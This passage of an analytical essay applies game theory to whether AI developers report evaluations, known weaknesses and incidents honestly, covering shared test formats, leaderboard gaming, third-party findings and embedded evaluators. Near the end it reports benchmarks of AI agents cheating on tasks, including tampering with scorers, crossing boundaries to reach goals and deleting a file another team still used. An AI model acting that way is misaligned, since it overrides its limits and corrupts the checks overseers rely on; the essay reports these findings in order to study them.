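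Several models extend this reasoning to AI. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, simulate populations of users, developers and regulators who copy whichever behaviour is paying off. Developers gain by complying when

*uxz* > *c*,

where *u* is the punishment for breaking the rules, *x* the share of users who trust AI systems, *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules and *c* the cost of compliance. With the model's values of *u* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5, the product of the two shares must exceed one third. Even if 80% of users trust the systems and 40% of regulators enforce the rules, the product is 0.32, and developers cut corners.

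Regulators in the basic version of the model never keep enforcing, however severe the punishment, because enforcement costs them money and earns them nothing. Rewarding them for catching offenders can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators find nobody to catch and stop looking, and unsafe development returns. The most promising remedy in the model is for users to trust AI systems only when the regulator has a good reputation. This works when enforcement is cheap. When the researchers raised its cost from 0.5 to 5, above the benefit of 4 that regulators get from adoption, users' conditional trust was no longer enough to keep regulators enforcing.

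Auditors' incentives also depend on how governments pay them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, who choose whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught fails to reward good regulators, because they deter their clients from unsafe behaviour and so earn no bounties. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This works only if the government can discover some of the misses itself.

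High initial cooperation does not make up for weak enforcement. In the evolutionary model in *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), the initial shares of cooperating companies, users and regulators each range from 20% to 80%. When rewards and penalties were both small, every starting point led to lasting non-cooperation. With a coordination standard, by contrast, early adopters can carry an industry past its tipping point. So if adoption of a common format surges after a well-supported launch and then fades, the format was probably asking companies to act against their interests.

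Customers can sometimes take the regulator's place. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community whose members choose between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. Members tell each other what went wrong, and under certain conditions the audited agent displaces the other once enough of them have adopted it. But auditing isn't generally enough to prevent harm, because the agent's measure of harm may differ from the community's. The model concerns competing AI agents, so it is only indirect evidence about developers' reports. Users in the model also eventually learn that something went wrong, while a reader of a selective report may never find out.

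### Repeated play without an enforcer

Rivals that release models year after year can punish each other. Imagine that Alder and Birch each follow a simple rule: report fully until the other reports selectively, then report selectively for ever. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company gives to profit from the next release relative to this one. A company that keeps to the rule gets

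*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A company that cheats now gets *T* once and *P* from then on:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is the gap between the temptation payoff and what the company earns once trust has collapsed. In the reporting game, the threshold is (40 − 30)/(40 − 20), or 0.5. δ reflects impatience and the chance that the competition will continue. If a company discounts the next release by 10% and sees an 80% chance of a comparable one, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above the threshold, so it reports fully.

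When δ is high, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, but so can selective reporting, if each company expects the other to report selectively forever. Rivals who interact repeatedly therefore still have to coordinate on honesty.

Cheating that is hard to see weakens the threat. If the rival notices selective reporting with probability *q* after each release, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[(*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)].

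When *q* is 1, this is the original formula. When *q* is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the company with a δ of 0.72 now cheats. Developers can raise *q* by testing each other's public models, but these tests don't uncover internal incidents or training data. Customers also raise *q* while they keep checking. *Trust or Check?* (2026) includes users who check a developer every round until it has behaved well for a set number of rounds, then check only occasionally. If real customers do the same, a developer with a spotless record has the best opportunity to cheat.

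As in a stag hunt, more players make the arrangement more fragile, because any one of them can end it by lapsing. Retaliation is also hard to target in a large group, since a company that stops reporting fully to punish one cheat harms the honest companies too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the speed of development. In the cases its model was fitted to, adding competing labs raised the total risk, even though each lab might devote a smaller share of its computing power to research.

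Standards are even harder to sustain when companies expect the race to end. If both companies know which release will be the last, both will cheat on it because they have no future cooperation to lose. That leaves them no reason to comply on the release before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release. People don't usually follow this reasoning all the way back, but *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that cooperation in experiments with a known end tends to break down in the late rounds. In its own 15-round games, which hid the length from the players, language models cooperated at average rates of 89% to 95% through the last round.

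AI developers don't know when their race will end, but some may expect one company to win a decisive lead. A large enough prize raises *T*. If hiding a bad result could secure $200 million instead of $40 million, the threshold in the reporting game would rise from 0.5 to 0.94. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played companies in a race with a prize of 4 in each round and a final prize of 100. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps, while safe development moved them one. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and players couldn't know which round would be the last. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. By analogy, trailing companies, which have the least to lose if trust collapses, are the most likely to abandon a common reporting standard.

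Cooperation is more likely among a small group of patient companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that can race or pause, and finds that greater patience, a higher risk of catastrophe and faster progress on safety all favour pausing. That result concerns the pace of development, which rivals can partly observe. Omissions from a report are harder to observe, so two patient companies could plausibly keep an agreement on pace but break one on reporting.

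### Would developers disclose everything anyway?

An older argument in economics implies that none of these mechanisms is necessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers will voluntarily reveal the quality of their products because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which, and they pay more for a higher expected score. If nobody publishes, customers expect 50 from each, so the developer with 90 publishes. The other four now average 40, so the developers with 70 and 50 publish too. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and customers can work out that the last developer scored 10. Economists call this unravelling.

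This is the best argument for leaving disclosure to the market. It doesn't rely on goodwill, repeated play or a regulator, and it gives even mediocre companies a reason to be open. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions on which it rests, in addition to the requirement that outsiders can verify what a seller discloses:

1. Products differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality.
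2. Each seller knows its own quality fully, and buyers don't.
3. Disclosure costs nothing.
4. The seller is a monopolist, or sellers compete without reacting strategically to each other.
5. Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
6. Buyers are alike.
7. Buyers draw the correct conclusion from silence.
8. Everyone knows how quality is distributed among the products on sale.

The unravelling can stop if any one of these conditions fails. When disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality find it worthwhile. Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones stay quiet. Sellers who must reveal whatever they learn may choose to learn less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. A developer could likewise avoid running a test whose result it might have to publish, and then truthfully say that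 it had not done the evaluation.

Buyers are often not suspicious enough when a seller discloses nothing. Restaurants generally did not publish their hygiene reports until regulations made them, although by the logic of unravelling the cleanest should have started and the rest followed. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the players withholding information had, on average, correctly expected this. Buyers of AI systems get little such feedback, since they seldom find out what a developer left unsaid.

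Openness can also hurt an entire industry. All cigarette makers, even those with less harmful products, were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that sellers with good products may stay silent even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which lowers profits. Both effects are possible in frontier AI, where a few large companies compete closely and a frank account of one model's dangers may alarm people about every model.

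The argument therefore applies to some AI records much better than to others. It fits headline capability scores reasonably well, because customers care about them, developers already have them, and outsiders can check them by testing the public model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) observes that companies have an incentive to disclose evaluation results because the results help market their products. It also finds that companies often don't disclose whom they work with to evaluate risks. The argument fits unwelcome findings and internal incidents less well, because customers may not know there was anything to disclose and so can't infer anything from a company's silence.

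A common template could help here, even when nobody enforces the content of reports. If every developer's report has a field for failed safety tests, an empty field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a free-form report. This works only as long as developers can't fill the field with something harmless.

### Same form, missing content

Two developers, Alder and Birch, and a new rival, Cedar, are discussing a template for describing their models. Large customers want all three to use the same one. A shared template is worth $4 million to each company, and reverting to its own is worth $1 million, so they agree within a week.

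Each company then has to fill in the report, which includes a field for known weaknesses. In tests, Alder's coding agent occasionally deleted users' files, Birch's model gave dangerous medical advice in some languages, and Cedar's model passed a safety test only on the fourth attempt. Each company can report its problem or mention something milder instead. A company that leaves its problem out gains $3 million in extra business and costs each of the other two $2 million, partly in lost sales and partly because customers come to trust all such reports less.

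| Who leaves out the unwelcome result | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alder | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Alder and Birch | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each company earns $3 million more by leaving out its result, whatever the others do. All three therefore leave theirs out, and each ends up with $3 million instead of the $4 million it would have had if all had reported theirs. Each still uses the shared template, because returning to its own would cost another $3 million. An industry survey would show every company using the common format and completing every field. Companies keep to the template without enforcement because it is a coordination standard. Filling it in candidly is an obligation standard, so it has to be enforced.

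*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model of a company selling an AI system to a business customer. The vendor chooses how open to be to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. In equilibrium, the vendor is exactly as open as buyers require, and how much harm it prevents depends on how likely outsiders are to gather usable evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

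In one worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. When customers find it very hard to switch vendors and nobody conducts independent audits, the vendor's precautions reduce the chance to 37%. Locked-in customers hardly monitor, because they have little use for evidence of problems. Making it easier to switch reduces the chance of harm to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. These numbers are illustrative, but the vendor is equally open in all three cases, so a reader who sees only the required documents can't distinguish a careful vendor from a careless one.

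Selective reporting also occurs where everyone's results come from the same procedure. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to compare anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions could help even when the models were identical, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem with financial ratings, where the published ratings can be too favourable even if each agency's ratings are unbiased, because sellers shop around and disclose selectively.

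Even full and honest reporting can mislead when it measures the wrong thing, and penalties for dishonesty will not fix that. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that mandatory report cards led hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improved their published results without improving care. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI companies learn from their scores what 13 benchmarks reward. Because users' needs differ from what the benchmarks measure, scores drift away from users' satisfaction even though no one misreports a result. Keeping the test questions and their weighting private narrowed this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

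### A "classic coordination failure"?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including full reporting, independent verification and structured accounts of uncertainty. A lab that adopted the code alone would bear its burdens "without reciprocal benefits when competitors do not adopt", which Navaie calls a "classic coordination failure".

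If that is literally true, the code is like the expensive shared tests in the stag hunt, and labs only need assurance that their rivals will join. But adopting alone hurts a lab just as much in a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is whether a lab would still gain by skipping the work when all its rivals were doing it.

Navaie's account of the industry suggests that a lab would gain by skipping outside verification while its rivals waited for theirs. Verification takes time, and speed brings advantages in funding, hiring and market position, so *T* exceeds *R*. The proposed remedies support the same conclusion. Conferences would reject safety papers that didn't comply, funders would pay for outsiders to try to refute important claims, and regulators would write the requirements into codes and purchasing rules. Each remedy changes the payoffs, as Navaie says, whereas in a true coordination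 problem a pledge that took effect once every lab had signed could be enough.

A prisoner's dilemma is therefore the better description, at least for the expensive parts of the code. "Coordination failure" is reasonable in the broad sense that sensible individual choices leave everybody worse off, but taken literally it would lead reformers to seek agreement when they need enforcement. Navaie's plan does include enforcement through random checks on published work, so that the expected penalty for faking evidence rises with the chance of selection, as the penalty condition requires.

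Navaie's own evidence doesn't settle the matter. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent check of its central claim, which takes more effort. A standard that each party gains by breaking could produce this pattern, but so could a stag hunt in which nobody trusts anyone. The sample is also tiny, and only one person coded it. A better test would give labs a conditional pledge and a reliable way to see whether the others were complying. If they kept the pledge without any penalty for breaking it, Navaie's label would be right.

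### What the theory predicts for AI records

Every common format for AI records includes some rules that developers want everyone, including themselves, to follow and others that each developer would like only its rivals to obey. The predictions below therefore apply to parts of each format rather than to whole formats. "Outside pressure" means pressure from the law, customers, insurers or professional opinion.

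Developers can be expected to share evaluation software and file formats readily, but to argue about tasks and settings. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect such arguments to intensify. The more that market access, regulation or reputation depends on a benchmark, the more a company gains by steering the design towards its own strengths, so companies have reason to distort any benchmark important enough to standardise.

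If payoffs explain which standards companies follow, companies should fill in the parts of model documentation that benefit them. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index says that published terms of use can help a developer defend itself in court, and that change logs make its models easier to build on. Yet it lists Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI among the companies that disclosed no protocol for numbering model versions. This counts slightly against the theory, since such a protocol seems easy to provide and useful to customers. Either those companies saw little demand for it, or payoffs explain less about documentation than the theory implies.

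Incident reports are the hardest case, because an honest report can become evidence against its author. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites cyber insurance as an example. It recommends a government database that accepts voluntary, anonymised reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise argues that companies can disclose sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. Confidentiality makes honest reporting less risky, so it should increase reporting even where companies are not fined for failing to report.

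| Format | Should spread without outside pressure | Should need outside pressure | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation protocols | Shared test software and file formats | Identical settings, and publication of every result | Rivals publish unflattering results under identical settings for several releases without pressure, or ignore a prominent file format that would save them all work |
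| Model documentation | Common headings, and fields that help to sell or defend the product | Full accounts of training data, failed tests and known weaknesses | Developers fill in the unwelcome fields in checkable detail before anyone demands it, or keep incompatible headings although customers compare them |
| Incident schemas | Common dates, categories and severity levels | Prompt reports of serious incidents that outsiders would not have discovered | Developers regularly publish such incidents without a duty or legal protection, or confidential channels and credible penalties leave reporting unchanged |

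## Shared evaluation protocols

Most evidence up to December 2026 fits the predictions about evaluation protocols. The main surprise is that evaluators often leave test settings out of their records, even when they have nothing to hide.

### One model, one test, nine scores

Suppose Alder runs its model Alder-3 five times on each of 100 tasks, of which 40 are easy, 30 medium and 30 hard. On each attempt, the model has a 90% chance of solving an easy task, a 50% chance of solving a medium one and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. Alder can report the average success rate over all attempts. It can also report the share of tasks solved in at least one of the five attempts, known as pass@5, or the share solved in all five.

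Scoring and tools can vary too. In the second row of the table, a strict scorer rejects one correct answer in ten, for example because of its formatting. In the third row, the scorer is lenient again, but the model has a terminal, which raises its chance of solving a medium task to 90%. The table shows expected scores.

| Settings | Average attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
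| No tools, lenient scorer | 54% | 81% | 25% |
| No tools, strict scorer | 49% | 80% | 15% |
| Terminal, lenient scorer | 66% | 82% | 41% |

Alder could truthfully report 15% or 82%. The settings also interact, so the terminal adds 16 points if all five attempts must succeed but only one point if a single success is enough (pass@5). A customer who knows that two companies allowed different tools therefore can't correct for the difference without knowing how each company counted attempts.

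Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that the website LLM Stats gave OpenAI's GPT-5 84.7% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two groups may have tested different models.

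### What has to match

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators judge them. Evaluators should always judge answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. Finding out the most that each model can do may require different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's abilities. Developers can therefore have a legitimate reason to use different settings from their rivals.

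For two scores to be comparable, evaluators need to match the following or, where they differ on purpose, record the difference:

- **Model:** the exact version, the company that serves it, and whether its safeguards were on. Some providers serve compressed versions that perform worse.
- **Test:** the version, the questions included and the wording of the prompts.
- **Tools:** internet access, other software, and the program that connects the model to them (the harness).
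- **Effort:** the number of attempts, the limit on output length, the amount of reasoning allowed, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.
- **Scoring:** the marking rules, the person or model that applies them, and the way evaluators combine several attempts.
- **Checks:** the search for cheating and technical faults, and the margin of error.

Evaluators also have to keep the questions they use for experiments and tuning separate from the questions they report results on. NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test, which nobody should look at during tuning. It calls ignoring this separation "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

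The separation makes the final score less precise. A 100-task test might leave 25 tasks for that score. At a true success rate of 54%, the standard error with one attempt per task is about 10 percentage points on 25 tasks, compared with 5 on all 100. A developer that tunes on every task gets a score that looks both higher and more precise, and readers can't detect the tuning from the published percentage.

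### What public reports leave out

Reuel and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches the public. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and interviewed 12 evaluators and policy specialists to decide what a good report should contain. They then built software that combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and basic facts about models. By 4 June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations.

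The software traces each score to a particular part of a particular test. A score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH", for example, turns out to be its accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. The software then computes four signals:

| Signal | Question | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Temperature and output limit, plus the harness, test plan and limits for AI agents | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required item |
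| Completeness | Does the documentation explain the benchmark? | 28 fields, including its purpose and known limitations | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Whether the developer, an outsider or both reported it | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had only one reporter |
| Comparability | Do different reports agree? | Differences above a 5% threshold | 94 of 181 comparable groups of scores, or 51.9%, exceeded it |

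The output limit was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. The test plan and limits were always missing for tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider both reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

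These figures probably make public reporting look worse than it is. The database holds only what volunteers contribute and what software can collect from leaderboards and test programs. A developer that describes its settings in the prose of a long report could still count as having left them out, and an average of exactly zero suggests this happened. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software also identified only 77.4% correctly, so some apparent disagreements may be between results from two different tests.

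Results on well-known tests may be more consistent than the 51.9% figure implies. About 900 pairs of model and benchmark had more than one reporter, and the software flagged a disagreement in only 7.2% of them. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, but only six had a flagged gap between reporters.

Even so, much of the gap in reporting is due to neglect, since outside evaluators with no model to sell omitted more than 80% of the same information. But because careless omissions are so common, developers who leave out settings to flatter their models are hard to identify.

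Reuel and colleagues call fragmented reporting "a coordination problem", so their tool shows readers what is missing without grading anyone. But they observe that fragmentation harms the people who use test results rather than those who produce them. This puts *b* close to zero in the threshold formula, so fuller reporting won't spread from one developer to the next. For that to change, readers would have to start rejecting unexplained scores, or recording the settings would have to become so easy that nobody avoided it.

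### A common file format and common software

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, already takes the second approach. It is a shared data schema and public repository for test results, connected with the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards. A record lists the model, benchmark, metric, score, test software and evaluator, and whether the evaluator is independent of the developer. It also has fields for settings such as temperature. One record shows that the company Writer tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and that the model answered 84.3% correctly.

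Converters translate results into this schema from three existing test programs: HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect. Evaluators can therefore adopt it with little effort and keep using the program they prefer. The schema supplies all the run data for Evaluation Cards, but the 30 organisations in that database cannot all be counted as adopters, because only some of the results were contributed directly. Others came from converters or from software that copied public leaderboards. The format has spread among researchers who compile results, and its use is weak evidence of what developers have chosen to do.

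Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. It sends questions to a model, handles errors, scores the answers and saves a log. Because the test and the model are separate modules, an evaluator can test another developer's model without rewriting the test. NAAIMES recommends Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, because shared software reduces programming mistakes and makes results easier to repeat.

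This is the easiest kind of coordination standard to start. Its *v* in the threshold formula is high because even a lone user doesn't have to build its own software. Each additional user adds tests that the others can run. No government needs to require it, and the network's endorsement gives newcomers an obvious place to start. But NAAIMES addresses outside evaluators, so its endorsement is weaker evidence of what frontier developers use for their own tests.

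Shared software doesn't guarantee shared settings either. Alder and Birch could both use Inspect while one allowed five attempts and the other allowed one. Readers could easily find the difference in the logs if both companies published them.

### Official guidance and OpenAI's playbook

Governments have also agreed on much of the method. The UK institute, AISI, traces the agreement to workshops that the network held in San Diego in 2025. The network completed its first best-practice document, which is voluntary, when members met in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance should make evaluations more comparable and builds on an earlier draft by the US standards agency NIST.

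The agreement is fairly narrow. It covers existing, automatically scored tests, mostly of capability, but not how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. These excluded tests are the most likely to embarrass a developer, so the theory predicts slower agreement on them. They are also harder to design, which is a simpler explanation. The network plans to turn to agents next, which may show which explanation matters more.

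OpenAI has published a playbook for third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its reports. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, evaluators should disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks they made on the results. Nearly all of this also appears in the NAAIMES document, so OpenAI and the ten governmental members of NAAIMES broadly agree on what a test report should contain. Neither list specifies which tests a developer must run or what result should stop a release.

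OpenAI reports using the playbook's principles in its work with AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. It also takes part in the ISO/IEC committee SC 42 and helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. This contrasts with the absence that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described in 2025. However, joining a committee is much easier than accepting its verdict on a model, so the change is better evidence of interest in a common format than of willingness to follow one.

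### Which tests, and what counts as a bad result?

Developers and evaluators still choose their own tests. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, those teams studied subjects including deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. A good reason for this variety is that a team with a new method may find a danger that a fixed list of tests would miss. But it also means that two models can both have passed "external testing" without taking any of the same tests.

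Evaluation Cards offers some evidence that outsiders check the abilities that help to sell a model less often than they check its safety. The developer was the only source of results in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones, but 0.8% for safety benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, was the only source for GPT-5's scores on FrontierMath and HumanEval, which measure mathematics and programming. Safety results could still be the hardest to find, because the database can't count unfavourable tests that nobody published.

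Each developer prefers the test on which its model does best, but it can report its rival's favourite test as well as its own. This differs from the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different options and one must give way for them to coordinate. Because no developer has to give way, there is little pressure to settle on a common set of tests. Developers can keep their favourites without causing any visible breakdown, while their customers receive tables of results that only partly overlap.

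It is even harder to agree on thresholds, the results at which a developer must add safeguards, delay a release or take some other precaution. Neither NAAIMES nor Evaluation Cards sets any, and OpenAI defines serious risks through its own Preparedness Framework. Suppose Alder must delay a model that helps with cyberattacks on more than 10% of test tasks, while Birch has set its limit at 20%. If both companies' models reach 15%, Birch can sell its model while Alder must wait. Each company would like the other to have a strict limit and would gain by relaxing its own, so a common threshold is an obligation standard. Even if the companies agreed on a common measure, such as the text prediction figures (perplexity) that OpenAI released in November 2026, they would still have to agree on the limit.

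### What companies do with bad findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what happened after outside evaluators published bad results. Stephen Casper and his three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own public safety frameworks.

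Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company publicly linked a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

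The study is much better evidence about what companies report than about what they repair, so companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the problems. A company might fix a fault without announcing it, since crediting the person who found it confirms that the fault was serious. OpenAI, for example, credits testing by CAISI and AISI with "concrete improvements", a phrase too general for readers to learn which finding led to which change. The theory also predicts that companies will leave repairs unreported, because a company gets most of the benefit of a repair without describing it, while the description would benefit customers and other developers.

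Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. Such rules would at least distinguish companies that repair faults quietly from companies that do nothing.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually see only what a developer gives them. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly supported embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company and examine its systems directly. More than 100 researchers and practitioners, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions covering independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

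OpenAI published its own terms soon afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay can protect the public if a finding would help attackers, and it also lets a developer announce a problem and its solution on the same day.

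On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The non-profit Transluce had described its terms three days earlier, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can be set against the letter's conditions:

| The letter's condition | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, within the publication limits below, but OpenAI must approve its staff |
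| Companies use several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI chose four |
| Evaluators can publish, subject to brief redactions for reasons such as security and privacy | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Evaluators have protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce can take disputes to an OpenAI oversight committee, but describes no such protection |
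| Evaluators have access like that of senior employees | Transluce can study selected models, tests and records, and says this isn't comparable to employee-level access |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with limited access. Its paper, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stresses that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the pilot programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed that the pilot didn't meet the pledge, but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to act. He added that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling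 a separate commitment under a White House accord. Public opinion, a rival's promise and an agreement with the government may all have influenced the pilot, so it is poor evidence of what a developer would do without pressure.

One would expect an obligation standard to produce this gap between the pledge and the pilot. Full access exposes trade secrets and bad results, and each company would benefit from being less open than its rivals. Security is also a legitimate reason for caution. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. If OpenAI then grants access close to the pledge while its rivals offer less, there will be less reason to call this an obligation standard.

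Evaluators face a similar temptation, because if one group refuses a restrictive contract, another can accept it and get the access. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the open letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fell short of it. That may have been the right decision, because limited access can reveal more than none. But it shows why evaluators have difficulty upholding a list of minimum conditions by themselves.

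Agreeing on how to describe the conditions is easier. Transluce will document its terms using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum also lists METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters. An evaluator gives up little by using the same headings as others, and readers can then see what each company allowed.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, but a reader who knew only that "METR reviewed the report" could easily assume that they had inspected the underlying evidence.

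### A comparison that needs nobody's agreement

One tester can avoid many of these problems by running the same tests on every developer's public models. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. Developers don't have to agree on a format, because Gray Swan chooses the settings and does the scoring.

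*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

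*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a July test by AISI cheated on cybersecurity tasks. This seems to give a different picture, but it shows whether each model cheated at all rather than how often. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 125 independent runs, since 1 − 0.992¹²⁵ ≈ 0.63. It could therefore have the lowest cheating rate in a ranking and still appear on a list of models that cheated.

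Gray Swan's approach also gives developers less reason to hide bad results. In the earlier reporting game, Alder gained by leaving such results out of its report. It gains little by doing so if Gray Swan publishes results from the same tests for both companies. As long as customers read the tracker, it can partly replace a penalty for hiding results, without a law or an agreement among developers.

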